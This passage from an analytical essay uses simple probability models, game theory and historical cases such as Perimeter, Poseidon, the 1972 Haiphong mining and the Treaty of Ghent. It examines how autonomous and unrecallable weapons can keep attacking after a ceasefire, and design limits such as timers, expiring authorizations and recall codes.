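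Aircraft can stay up much longer than this. Horowitz and colleagues report that uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours, twice as long as the longest B-2 bomber missions. In 2018 Leys described a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to let several drones fly to an objective where communications are poor and then find, identify and kill their targets. The group would have one human operator, or none directly in charge. An aircraft with both that endurance and that software could still be searching for targets three days after a ceasefire.

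### Counting the attacks after a halt

A simple model shows how much the length of time matters. Suppose n weapons are active at the moment of the halt and none can receive an order. Each can attack only once, and while it is active it finds a target at a constant rate h. A weapon with time L left therefore has a probability of 1 − e^(−hL) of attacking before it expires. Suppose also that the weapons' remaining lives are spread evenly between 0 and T. This is roughly what happens if crews launch at a steady pace and every weapon lasts for T. Averaging the probability over all values of L from 0 to T gives the share of weapons that still attack:

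1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

Multiplying this share by n gives the expected number of attacks. The table compares sixty loitering munitions with sixty weapons waiting on the seabed. The rates are invented for illustration.

| | Loitering munitions | Seabed weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Number active at the halt (n) | 60 | 60 |
| Longest remaining life (T) | 6 hours | 90 days |
| Rate of finding a target (h) | 0.1 an hour | 0.005 a day |
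| hT | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Share that still attack | 25% | 19% |
| Expected attacks | About 15 | About 12 |
| When they come | 12 in the first three hours, 3 in the next three | 7 in the first month, 4 in the second, 1 in the third |

The seabed weapons make fewer attacks than the loitering munitions, but they are much worse for the ceasefire. If the fighting stops at noon, the loitering munitions can keep attacking through the afternoon, but they are all gone by six o'clock. Each government then knows that any later attack must have another cause. With the seabed weapons, if a ship blows up in the seventh week, the cause may be a weapon left over from the war or one that somebody laid the night before.

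The formula also shows why counting attacks can mislead. The share depends on h and T only through their product, so a weapon that searches well for an afternoon can produce as many attacks as one that searches badly for a season. Old weapons can look much worse by this measure. If sixty ballistic missiles are in the air when the halt takes effect and all of them work, they make four times as many strikes as the loitering munitions, but they all land within half an hour.

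Assuming an endurance of six hours favors those who worry about drones. Sixty munitions with the V2U's one-hour endurance would make only about three attacks at the same rate of finding targets.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. Spreading the remaining lives evenly ignores that some older weapons will already have attacked before the halt, so the weapons left will have somewhat more time remaining on average. Correcting for this raises the first total from 15 to 16 and barely changes the second. A rush of launches just before the deadline would matter more. If crews launched all sixty munitions in the last few minutes, about 27 would attack, and if a navy laid all sixty seabed weapons on the last day, about 22 would.

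The rate h is also unlikely to stay constant, because people can adapt. Troops who know that stray drones are around can park under trees and stay off the roads until evening. If this cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.02 an hour, the number of attacks would fall from 15 to three or four. Ships can avoid a dangerous strait for an afternoon, but a country that depends on its ports can't keep them shut for three months. It would have to sweep the area, escort its ships or accept some losses. So people can best protect themselves from weapons that would soon expire anyway.

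The seabed total also depends on how long the weapons last. If they stayed active for up to a year instead of 90 days, at the same daily rate, about 32 of the 60 would attack. The model does not include the damage per attack, and a torpedo that sinks a ship with a hundred people on board is much worse than a drone that burns a truck.

A government that sees a ceasefire coming can prevent all these attacks by stopping launches early, about a minute ahead for shells, half an hour for ballistic missiles and six hours for the loitering munitions in the example. This is a real military disadvantage, since the enemy may keep attacking in the meantime, but negotiators could plan for it. The navy would have had to stop laying the seabed weapons three months before the halt, when the government probably did not know it would agree to one.

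The argument that this problem is old and temporary is therefore strong for short-lived weapons but weak for persistent ones. Mines show that belligerents can end a war while weapons they can't recall remain in the water, but also that the danger can continue long after the peace. The side that laid a moored mine can hand over a chart because the mine stays roughly in place, whereas a mobile underwater drone may be far from its last known position.

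The strength of this argument will depend on what armed forces buy next, and underwater drones appeal to them partly because they can operate for long periods. Garlauskas quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, as wanting uncrewed systems to make an attack on Taiwan miserable for China for a month. He was describing the length of a campaign, which a navy could sustain by replacing short-lived drones as they ran down. But the drones in the report would have to travel a long way from US bases, which favours endurance. Horowitz's 2026 article notes that Russia could in theory leave Poseidon near an enemy's coast for years.

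## The case that being unable to stop can strengthen deterrence

A state might want weapons that it cannot stop, because an opponent who knows about them has more reason to hold back. This idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining under the threat of nuclear war. He addressed the problem that leaders may not want to carry out a threat when the time comes. If a state uses nuclear weapons to answer an attack on its ally, it invites nuclear retaliation against its own cities, and the attacker can work this out beforehand. Schwartz and Horowitz recall in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that the French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

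Schelling argued that a state can make its threat believable by giving up the power to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here the drivers are North and South, and North's payoff is listed first.

| | South swerves | South drives on |
|---|---|---|
| North swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| North drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

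Each driver wants to drive on if the other will swerve. Suppose North throws its steering wheel out of the window while South is watching. North can no longer swerve, so South has to choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10). South swerves, and North gets its best result because it removed one of its own options.

South may have reason to swerve even if it isn't certain that North has thrown away its wheel. Let q be the probability South gives to this, and suppose that North will swerve if it still has its wheel. Swerving gives South −q on average and driving on gives 1 − 11q, so South should swerve if q is above 10%. If a crash gave South −2 instead of −10, q would have to be above 50%. This kind of commitment therefore suits the most destructive weapons, since even a sceptical opponent won't want to test it, while a threat to burn a few trucks would need much better proof.

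Before any crisis, a state could install a system that retaliates automatically if the enemy attacks and that its leaders cannot switch off. The enemy would then expect retaliation even if those leaders later preferred to hold back. Schelling called such a device a "little black box". Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes his argument that the more automatic the device is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". Johnson also suggests that leaders may lose less face by stepping back from a danger that nobody controls than by losing a test of wills.

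Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". If two mountain climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. States can do something similar by letting a crisis become more dangerous. If a standoff carries a 5% daily risk of a strike that neither side ordered, the risk over ten days is about 40%, and the side that cares less about the dispute may give way. Autonomous weapons near a border could add to that risk. But a weapon that cannot be recalled would remain dangerous after the other side gave way, whereas a climber can step back.

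### Showing the commitment in time

Being unable to stop a weapon deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, so a state may find it hard to demonstrate before a crisis. Borrowing an image from the strategist Herman Kahn, they compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. A state that can't demonstrate the automation loses the freedom to back down without gaining any deterrence.

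A government also has a reason to lie, because it could hope to deter the enemy at less risk to itself by announcing that its system has no off switch and secretly keeping one. The enemy knows this and will discount the announcement. Inspectors might settle the question by examining the software, but they would also learn how to fool it.

The commitment also has to come first. If South has already made itself unable to back down, North gains nothing by doing the same, and if both do it at once, they end up fighting. Both states can safely commit to automatic retaliation if each does so only for attacks on its own cities. The commitments become dangerous when both cover the same disputed territory. If South has already seized that territory, North must make it leave, which is usually harder than deterring the seizure. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to the embarrassment of visibly giving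 in.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, is the best-known example of automated retaliation, but it doesn't fit Schelling's argument very well. Horowitz and colleagues describe it mainly from interviews with former Soviet officers. In a crisis, someone would switch the system on, and light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected one, the system would check for a link to the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then fire communication rockets that would transmit launch codes to missile silos as they flew over the country.

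On this account, people still made the final decision. Former officials disagree about how automatic the system was, and some say the Soviet Union studied or even developed a dead hand but never deployed it. Johnson mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI.

If the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, it didn't tell the United States, so the system could hardly have worked as a public commitment. The former officers say its purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. If those leaders trusted that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. This could improve crisis stability even if the other side didn't know about the system. Perimeter also left Soviet leaders more control than Schelling's device would, because they could still order a halt while they were alive and in contact.

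Schwartz and Horowitz write that Perimeter would treat a lost communications link as a sign that the leaders were dead. The danger was that leaders who had survived but lost contact, and who wanted to negotiate, would have had to rely on the officers in the bunker to hold back. If the authorization to attack expired unless renewed, a loss of contact would instead cause it to lapse.

### The promise that goes with the threat

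Unlike a driver who swerves in a game of chicken, a state that gives in to a military threat may not be safe. Schelling himself held that a threat needs a matching assurance that the side making it won't shoot if the other side stops.

Adding a branch for compliance shows how an unrecallable weapon affects this. Suppose South has seized an island that is worth 2 to it, and North threatens a strike that would cost South 10 unless South leaves. South's payoffs are:

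| | No strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| South stays | 2 | −8 |
| South leaves (complies) | 0 | −10 |

Let r be the probability of a strike if South stays, and s the probability of a strike if it leaves. Staying is worth 2 − 10r and leaving is worth −10s, so South leaves only if complying lowers the probability of a strike by more than 0.2 (r − s > 0.2). The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

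| North's weapon | r | s | Value of staying | Value of leaving | South's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recallable, with hesitant leaders | 0.30 | 0.02 | −1 | −0.2 | Leaves |
| Automatic, and triggered only if South stays | 0.95 | 0.05 | −7.5 | −0.5 | Leaves |
| Already launched and beyond recall | 0.95 | 0.90 | −7.5 | −9 | Stays |

The hesitant leaders would probably not strike, yet their threat works because South can make itself almost safe by leaving the island. The weapon already on its way is far more likely to strike, but South would suffer nearly as much if it left as if it stayed, so it may as well stay.

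Schelling's device raises r, but to be useful it must also keep s low, so it has to detect compliance. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion fairly directly, but they would have much more trouble establishing that South's last company had left the island, or that the two governments had just agreed to give it until Friday. An enemy or a third party might also trick the system into striking. Johnson lists spoofing and false-flag operations among the ways that automated nuclear control could fail. He also expects machines to make it harder for a state to show resolve while also showing that it is willing to hold fire for now.

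A short period in which the weapons cannot be recalled weakens the promise less than a long one, because South can keep s low by staying under cover until the last munition expires.

### Poseidon

Russia has publicized its nuclear torpedo Poseidon much more than the Soviet Union publicized Perimeter. Poseidon, then called Status-6, became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a document describing it, supposedly by accident. Centrum.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* reports that US intelligence believed the leak was deliberate. President Vladimir Putin confirmed the project in 2018 and announced a successful test on 29 October 2025.

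The Khabarovsk, the submarine designed to carry the Poseidon torpedo, began sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026 (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). It can carry up to six Poseidons, but the Russian navy has not yet accepted it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. The torpedo was still being tested in late October, and Russian experts guess that the first ones will be on duty before 2030. That estimate comes from 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

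Published figures for Poseidon's top speed range from 60 to 100 knots, and estimates of its warhead's yield from about 2 to 100 megatons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which appeared in spring 2026, notes controversy over whether Poseidon exists and, if it does, how close it is to deployment. The Khabarovsk's trials are good evidence that Russia is serious about a submarine to carry the torpedo, but they don't show that the torpedo works.

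It is also unclear whether Poseidon could receive a recall order. One of the experts 凤凰网 cites says it can wait motionless in the ocean and set off when it receives a signal. If so, it must be able to receive some messages, at least while it waits. But because someone would still have to send the signal, a waiting Poseidon would help ensure that Russia could retaliate after a first strike without committing Russia to do so.

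If Russia could not recall Poseidon after launch, an American concession during its run to New York would not save the city, which is the problem in the last row of the table. Even from near Bermuda, the trip would take about ten and a half hours at 70 knots, Horowitz and colleagues calculate, which is a long time in a nuclear war.

Russia's Poseidon torpedo might deter mainly before anyone launches it. William Alberque, a former arms-control official, sees part of its value in the uncertainty it creates, according to Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, which relays a Telegraph report. Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon adds only a little to Russia's deterrent against the United States, because a torpedo cannot reach command posts or missile silos far inland.

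### Losing contact is not a commitment

Drones that lose their link in battle have little in common with a system that a state builds to guarantee retaliation. A crew launches a Hornet or a V2U to destroy something, whether or not the enemy has done anything it was warned against. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone looks the same to the enemy, who usually can't tell whether the crew can still recall it. Even the unit doing the jamming may not know whether it has succeeded. The loss of contact also comes after the attack has begun, which is too late to deter it.

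The enemy can sometimes get better evidence from hardware. Soldiers who recover an AI version of the Molniya can see that it has no control antenna. This is mainly evidence that Russia cannot stop such a drone after launch, so it raises s. They learn little about whether Russia would launch one in response to some future provocation.

The robotic sentries in Leys's Korean scenario, which cut their own link once they trigger a strike, come closer to Schelling's idea. They would make retaliation more certain if North Korean troops crossed the border. But once the sentries triggered a strike, neither Washington nor a North Korean retreat could stop it. A state that wanted the deterrent effect with less of this risk could set the response in advance but keep a way to halt it after the enemy complied. That would again leave the enemy wondering whether leaders might halt the response too early.

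### What research on automated threats has found

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. They ran survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents considered a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. The researchers randomly varied the type of threat and measured how likely respondents thought Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO took those actions, and how willing respondents were to give in.

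Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones, whether or not Russia used automation. All three studies also gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that humans would carry out, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The result modestly supports Schelling's mechanism. It is less informative about whether a state could convince a rival government, with its own intelligence services and suspicions, that it had really given up control.

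The public also thought that automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, though the politicians did not. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that this fear could make coercion more effective, because brinkmanship works by making the other side feel at risk. But if people think an accident could happen even after they give in, the same fear makes the threatening state's promise to stop less credible. Compared with ambiguous threats, automated ones also made the public see Russia as more threatening and increased support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that states adopt such systems.

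So far, nuclear powers have mostly preferred to advertise human control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. This fits leaders' wish to keep the freedom to change course, which Schelling's device would take away. Players in a RAND wargame changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, but they could change them back.

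Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan among the insecure nuclear powers that might be tempted by automation, though he stresses that there is not yet enough evidence to test such predictions. If he is right, the states most tempted to automate retaliation may also have relatively poor sensors and vulnerable communications. Their systems would then be more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and an order to halt would be less likely to reach them.

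## The case that weapons can be built to stop without a link

A weapon that needs an order to stop is dangerous whenever no order can reach it. Engineers can instead build one that stops by itself unless something keeps it going. On this view, when a drone hits a truck ten minutes into a ceasefire, the cause is a design decision, and a different one would have prevented the strike.

The basic decision is what the weapon should do when no message arrives. It can attack unless told to stop, or stop unless told to continue. The government can control either design while the link works. Without a link, a weapon that attacks by default may strike after the war is over, and one that stops by default may abandon a strike its government still wants.

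The US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran most of the country's long-range nuclear forces during the Cold War, made its bombers stop by default. On warning of an attack, they could take off and fly towards the Soviet Union, but only as far as a set point outside its territory. A crew that had not received a valid go order by then turned back. SAC came to call this "positive control". The bombers would return after a false alarm or a radio failure, but they would also return in a real war if the go order failed to reach them.

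Positive control was a safeguard against starting a war by mistake, but it did less to help end one, because a crew that had received its go order and flown on needed no further order to continue. To protect a ceasefire, a weapon would have to require fresh permission at intervals or have some other limit that works after the attack has begun.

### Timers, batteries and boundaries

A timer is the simplest such limit. The clock starts at launch, and when it runs out the weapon disarms its fuze, lands or blows itself up. Jamming does not affect it. But someone has to choose the setting before anyone knows when the fighting will end, and a short setting is expensive. The sixty seabed weapons in the earlier example lasted up to 90 days and made about 12 attacks after the halt. With 14-day timers, they would make about two attacks, but the navy would have to replace each weapon more than six times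 as often to keep sixty in place.

Timers can also fail. If 1% fail in a field of 11,000 mines, 110 mines stay live and nobody knows which. A weapon that blows itself up when its time runs out visibly removes the danger but may hurt someone nearby. Disarming is quieter, but it leaves the explosive in place, and the other side cannot tell a disarmed mine from a live one.

A weapon can also stop working when its battery runs out. A drone comes down, and a mine with an electric fuze goes inert. Battery exhaustion is a good backup because it still works if the timer fails, and treaty rules require both a timer and a backup of this sort on some land mines. The shutdown date is less certain, though, because battery life varies with temperature and use, and a designer who wants every weapon to work for 90 days will fit a battery that often lasts longer.

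Under an area limit, a weapon's computer compares its position with a stored boundary and blocks any attack outside it. CNAS suggests that states could agree on off-limits areas for autonomous systems, and the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for limits on both time and area. A boundary can keep a drone out of a neutral country, but it does not protect people inside the permitted area when a ceasefire begins there. It also fails if the weapon miscalculates its position. Jamming that cuts the radio link often cuts satellite navigation too, and if the drone's own position estimate then drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it will be wrong by four kilometres after a 200-kilometre flight. An enemy could also send false navigation signals that place the drone outside its boundary, which would stop it from attacking.

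### Giving up when the link is lost

Many civilian drones fly home when they lose the controller's signal. A military drone could fly home, land or destroy itself after thirty seconds without a signal. The drone that lost contact at 11:35 would then have abandoned its mission almost 25 minutes before the noon ceasefire.

If drones had to return home or destroy themselves on losing their link, the enemy could defeat every one of them with a jammer. Returning home has other drawbacks. A drone with an hour of battery would have to turn back after about thirty minutes, which halves its reach. It would have to find its way without satellite signals, and troops on its own side would see an armed drone coming towards them. Self-destruction avoids the problems of returning but wastes the drone and may injure people underneath. Neither option would work for an underwater drone, which loses contact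 every time it dives.

The rule becomes more practical if the weapon can go without a signal for hours instead of seconds.

### Authorization that expires

A weapon with an expiring authorization may attack only for a set period, which restarts each time it receives a renewal. The government transmits renewals for as long as it wants the weapon to continue, and stops transmitting them to call a halt. Permission then expires even for weapons that a recall order could not reach, so jamming can no longer prolong the fighting by blocking recall orders.

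The drawback is that some weapons' permissions expire while the war is still on. Suppose the transmitter tries to renew a permission once an hour, and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. A permission lasting D hours then has a 0.7^D chance of expiring without renewal, counting an attempt in the final minute. A weapon on a long patrol needs repeated renewals, so the table also includes the chance of at least one lapse during 24 hours.

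| Length of permission | Expires without any renewal | Lapses at least once in 24 hours | Longest life after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 49% | Over 99.9% | 2 hours |
| 6 hours | 12% | 62% | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 1.4% | 6% | 12 hours |

A six-hour renewal period may be acceptable for a drone that needs only one renewal, but it is a poor choice for a day-long patrol. A twelve-hour period makes the patrol workable but leaves the other side exposed for up to half a day after the order to halt. Most weapons would lapse sooner, because their last renewal would have arrived some time before the order.

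These figures are too optimistic because jamming causes failures to cluster. A weapon that misses one renewal is probably in a jammed area and will miss the next. Suppose that jamming blocks every attempt in 40% of cases, and that half of the attempts succeed in the other 60%. The average success rate is still 30%, but now 55% of two-hour permissions expire without a renewal, compared with 41% of six-hour permissions and 40% of twelve-hour permissions. Extending permissions from six hours to twelve then prevents almost no expiries, but doubles the time a weapon can keep attacking after a halt.

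Designers could reduce the losses by letting a lapsed weapon wait for a late renewal and then resume. This would suit a weapon on the seabed better than one in the air. But a lapse would then pause the weapon rather than disarm it, so the other side would have to trust that nobody would ever send the renewal.

The bigger obstacle is probably that the device would burden commanders on every day of a war and benefit them mainly on the last. Varying how long each permission lasts would help. A government could issue twelve-hour permissions while nobody is negotiating and two-hour permissions once talks look serious. It would have to switch at least twelve hours before the halt, so that the longer permissions had expired by then.

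An expiring authorization also does not stop an officer who has the renewal codes and wants to keep fighting. Keeping the codes at headquarters would prevent this, but then an enemy could stop every weapon by destroying headquarters, a vulnerability that decentralized command is meant to avoid.

### Recall codes and forged signals

A government could leave its weapons set to attack by default and broadcast a coded recall to all of them at once, by satellite or from powerful ground stations. The weapons would only need to receive the signal, so they would not reveal their positions by transmitting. However, this works only where the signal gets through, and it gives the enemy a reason to forge the recall.

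The same worry has shaped nuclear missiles. A test missile carries a destruct mechanism that a safety officer can trigger by radio if the missile goes off course. The US Navy has also looked for a way to let a test missile's own computer trigger it, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. But the physicist Frankel (1990) pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that nuclear-armed missiles in service had no remote destruct command.

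Frankel thought this was odd given a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which required a country whose nuclear weapon was involved in an accident to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. He searched archives and asked former senior officials, and found no official study of how to do this after a launch. Frank von Hippel, another physicist, has also written that no system exists to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch of a land-based missile. A critic in an exchange published by the Arms Control Association objects that von Hippel gave no evidence for this.

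The main reason for leaving the command out was fear of sabotage. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, said a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. The paper also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all its missiles in flight. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they worried mainly about making the weapons more complicated and less reliable.

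Frankel replied that a proper code would make the risk of forgery negligible. In his design, each missile holds a random string of 32 ones and zeros, and only a signal containing the same string destroys it. There are about 4.3 billion such strings, so if the receiver stops accepting signals after 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random has about one chance in 43 million of success. Because every string is random, an enemy who learned one would know nothing more about the others. Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit, transmitting at only 12 watts, could send 50 codes six times each within ten minutes.

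This kind of authentication protects well against someone guessing a code, but a spy could still steal it. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several centres, so that a spy would have to penetrate more than one, but admitted that no method eliminates the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

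Recall codes are easier to steal from drones because drones crash behind enemy lines, where engineers can take them apart. If every drone held the same code, one wreck could let the enemy stop the whole fleet. Giving each drone its own code would limit the loss to that drone. A digital signature would be better still, since the drone would hold only the key for checking a recall message, not the one for signing it. The message should also carry a timestamp or serial number, or the enemy could record a genuine recall and replay it in the next battle.

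No authentication code can stop the enemy from jamming a genuine recall. If the weapon's authorization expires unless renewed, the enemy can stop it by blocking the renewals, without forging a stop signal. Authentication can still prevent a forged renewal, which matters if someone wants to wreck a ceasefire by keeping the other side's weapons active.

To reassure commanders, Frankel also proposed a "disable code" that leaders could send once they had irrevocably decided to attack. It would switch off the destruct mechanism for good, so a stolen destruct code would not work. This is sensible if the only fear is an unauthorized launch, but it is nearly useless for a ceasefire, because leaders who sent the code at the start of a war could not recall their weapons later.

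Dependable recall might also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel considered whether a president might "play chicken" with missiles that he could still destroy in flight, but thought the previous forty years gave little reason to expect it. The temptation is probably stronger with cheap drones, because a leader could send some towards a border and call them back at little cost.

The country under attack also has to believe that the weapon has stopped. Frankel noted that disarming a warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the target country could not see this and might retaliate anyway. He suggested destroying the warhead in space with a very small nuclear explosion, whose X-rays the target country could detect. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an uninhabited area, climb to where radar could see it and switch on a beacon. Drones could do much the same without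 satellites or nuclear explosions, if they had enough battery left.

### Haiphong

The United States used self-deactivating weapons on a large scale in North Vietnam, and the difficulty of proving that they were harmless became part of the peace negotiations. In the spring of 1972, with talks stalled and a North Vietnamese offensive under way, President Nixon decided to close the port of Haiphong. *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor* (Greer, 1997) reports that his advisers preferred mines to a blockade by ships because they wanted to avoid encounters at sea. Kennedy's advisers had valued a blockade because it let them control each encounter. Mines also suited a government that was withdrawing its forces, since a minefield needed no patrols and could go inert after a few months.

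The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* records that nine aircraft from the carrier Coral Sea dropped 36 mines in the approaches to the port on 8 May. The mines armed themselves 72 hours later. A US planning paper held by the National Security Archive says such a delay would give other countries' ships time to leave, and that any damage would be "self inflicted" because a captain would have chosen to enter waters openly declared unsafe. Twenty-seven foreign merchant ships remained in port, and Greer writes that no ship challenged the minefield.

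US aircraft kept mining North Vietnamese waters for eight months. They laid more than 11,000 Mark 36 Destructors (500-pound bombs with sensitive fuzes) and 108 larger mines, according to the retired Navy mineman Gonzales in *The Forgotten History*. Citing a 1975 Navy report, he says solar flares in August 1972 disturbed Earth's magnetic field and set off more than 4,000 destructors early, which the Navy then had to replace in a hurry. An outside disturbance can therefore disable a weapon through its target sensor, without a stop signal.

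Because the mines expired, aircraft had to return and lay more to keep a port closed, so the blockade worked somewhat like an authorization that needed renewing. When talks stalled in December, about six weeks before the ceasefire, Nixon ordered aircraft to mine Haiphong again. The new mines had fresh timers, so some were still live when the war ended.

The U.S. Navy planned for the removal of its mines before it laid the first one. *Damn the Torpedoes*, a Navy history of its mine clearance, explains that planners expected North Vietnam to demand removal and understood the Hague Convention of 1907 to require it. They therefore chose mines that a simple magnetic sweep could clear, and set most to self-destruct and the rest to go inert after a given time.

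In the Paris agreement of January 1973, the United States promised to remove, deactivate or destroy the mines. Operation End Sweep began on 6 February with four minesweepers off Haiphong, and a helicopter began sweeping the main channel on 27 February. The task force swept each area after the mines there had gone inert, to protect its crews.

Nixon suspended the minesweeping on 28 February because North Vietnam was slow to release American prisoners, and it resumed on 6 March. On 17 April the United States withdrew the force again to protest North Vietnamese ceasefire violations in Laos and Cambodia. The force resumed work after a new agreement in June and finished on 18 July. These interruptions were political. The Naval Historical Center's *Operation End Sweep* describes the sweeping as an attempt to influence Hanoi's behaviour, and a message from early March in the files of the CIA (1973)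 reports that the Americans could by then clear three ports at once.

This was unusual leverage, because the mines were expiring on schedule whether or not anyone swept them. The operation set off only one, on 9 March, after American and North Vietnamese newspapers had begun to comment on the lack of explosions. Hanoi probably lacked proof that would satisfy a ship's captain, and the United States could still bargain over providing it, although the timers had ended most of the danger. The task force supplied some of that proof by running an old landing ship, packed with foam and carrying a small volunteer crew, through the Haiphong channel eight times.

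The leverage shrank as the timers ran down. By the time of the June agreement, every mine was past the longest timer setting, so American negotiators could safely promise to finish within a month. The operation cost nearly $21 million, more than twice as much as laying the mines, and two helicopters were lost. The Navy lieutenant who wrote the detailed sweeping instructions estimated in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975) that clearing about 11,000 mines with long-lived batteries and no self-destruct or sterilizing devices would have taken years. Crews would have had to make hundreds of passes over each field, probably with heavy casualties.

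Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, who commanded the operation, said the timers, set before anyone laid the mines, had largely achieved its objective. He also warned against generalizing from it, because the Navy knew the location, type and settings of every mine. A mobile underwater drone with a 90-day timer could expire just as reliably, but there would be no known location to sweep. A captain would have to trust the government that set the timer, unless the drone was designed to surface and switch on a beacon when its time ran out.

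## Halt orders that came too late in past wars and crises

Before radio, a warship's crew could go on fighting for months after its government had made peace. We know what happened after these late attacks, so we can use them as a rough test of the arguments about drones.

### The Treaty of Ghent

When American troops under Andrew Jackson beat a British army at New Orleans on 8 January 1815, neither government had ordered its forces to stop fighting, although people often cite the battle as an example of a halt order that came too late. British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but under Article 1 hostilities would stop only once both governments had ratified it. They did not exchange ratifications until late on 17 February. The introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* places the battle "after the official peace", which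 the treaty text on the same page contradicts. Earlier news of the signing might have persuaded the generals to wait, but they would have been within their rights to fight.

The treaty made allowance for some fighting after ratification. Article 2 required both governments to send orders to their forces immediately, and it set a deadline for each part of the world based roughly on how long the news would take to arrive.

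| Waters | Days after ratification | Deadline, counted from 17 February 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the North American coast and the nearby Atlantic | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, the Gulf of Mexico, the West Indies, the British and Irish Channels | 30 | 19 March |
| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
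| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Rest of the world | 120 | 17 June |

Peace agreements commonly set later deadlines for ending hostilities in more distant seas. The preliminary peace between Britain and France in 1783 allowed twelve days in the Channel and five months in the most distant seas. Such clauses dealt with property. A side could keep an enemy ship captured before the deadline but had to return one captured afterwards.

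The US frigate Constitution captured two British warships off Madeira on 20 February, three days after ratification, and the US Navy kept one of them, the Cyane. On 23 March the American sloop Hornet defeated the Penguin in the South Atlantic, killing 14 of its crew. Both fights took place well before the deadlines, so Britain could not claim the ships back under Article 2.

The war's last sea fight came after even the longest deadline had passed. The American sloop Peacock had sailed from New York on 23 January, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) I*. On 30 June it met the Nautilus, a much weaker brig of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait off Java. The deadline for those waters had passed six weeks earlier. The crew of the Nautilus had just received official confirmation of the peace, and its captain, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, sent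 a boat across with the news. The Peacock's commander, Lewis Warrington, took the men in the boat prisoner and ordered Boyce to lower his flag. When Boyce refused, Warrington opened fire. Seven of the British crew died, and Boyce lost a leg.

Warrington said the men in the boat had not mentioned peace. He admitted that Boyce had called across to ask whether he knew of it, but said he took the question for a trick to let the brig escape under the guns of a nearby fort. The purser of the Nautilus swore that he had told the Americans about the peace. Theodore Roosevelt weighed both accounts in a chapter of his naval history, now online as Scriptorium's *Concluding Operations*. He found it hard to believe that the purser had said nothing, and pointed out that Warrington could have kept the weaker ship under his guns while he checked the report. The USS Constitution Museum's *A Parting Shot* (2015)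 adds that the prisoners claimed to have President Madison's proclamation of the peace. An American court of inquiry nevertheless cleared Warrington.

Warrington's problem resembles that of a drone that receives a recall signal it can't authenticate. The news of peace came from the enemy, who had an obvious reason to lie, and Warrington had himself used deception by approaching under British colours. But he could have asked to see the proclamation. He gave the Nautilus back the next day, and the peace held.

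The 90-day allowance was reasonable but tight. If the voyage from New York to Java was about 13,000 nautical miles, a ship carrying the news had to average six knots to arrive in time. It then had to find the Peacock, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

A modern ceasefire could copy Article 2 of the Treaty of Ghent but base its deadlines on how long each weapon stays active instead of how far the news has to travel. Drones like the V2U would get an hour, and the seabed weapons in the earlier example would get 90 days, the same as the treaty allowed for the southern oceans. Each side would then know how long to expect stray attacks and could agree not to treat them as violations. However, either side could disguise a new attack as a stray one. A captor in 1815 could also partly undo a late capture by returning the ship, which is impossible if a torpedo has sunk it.

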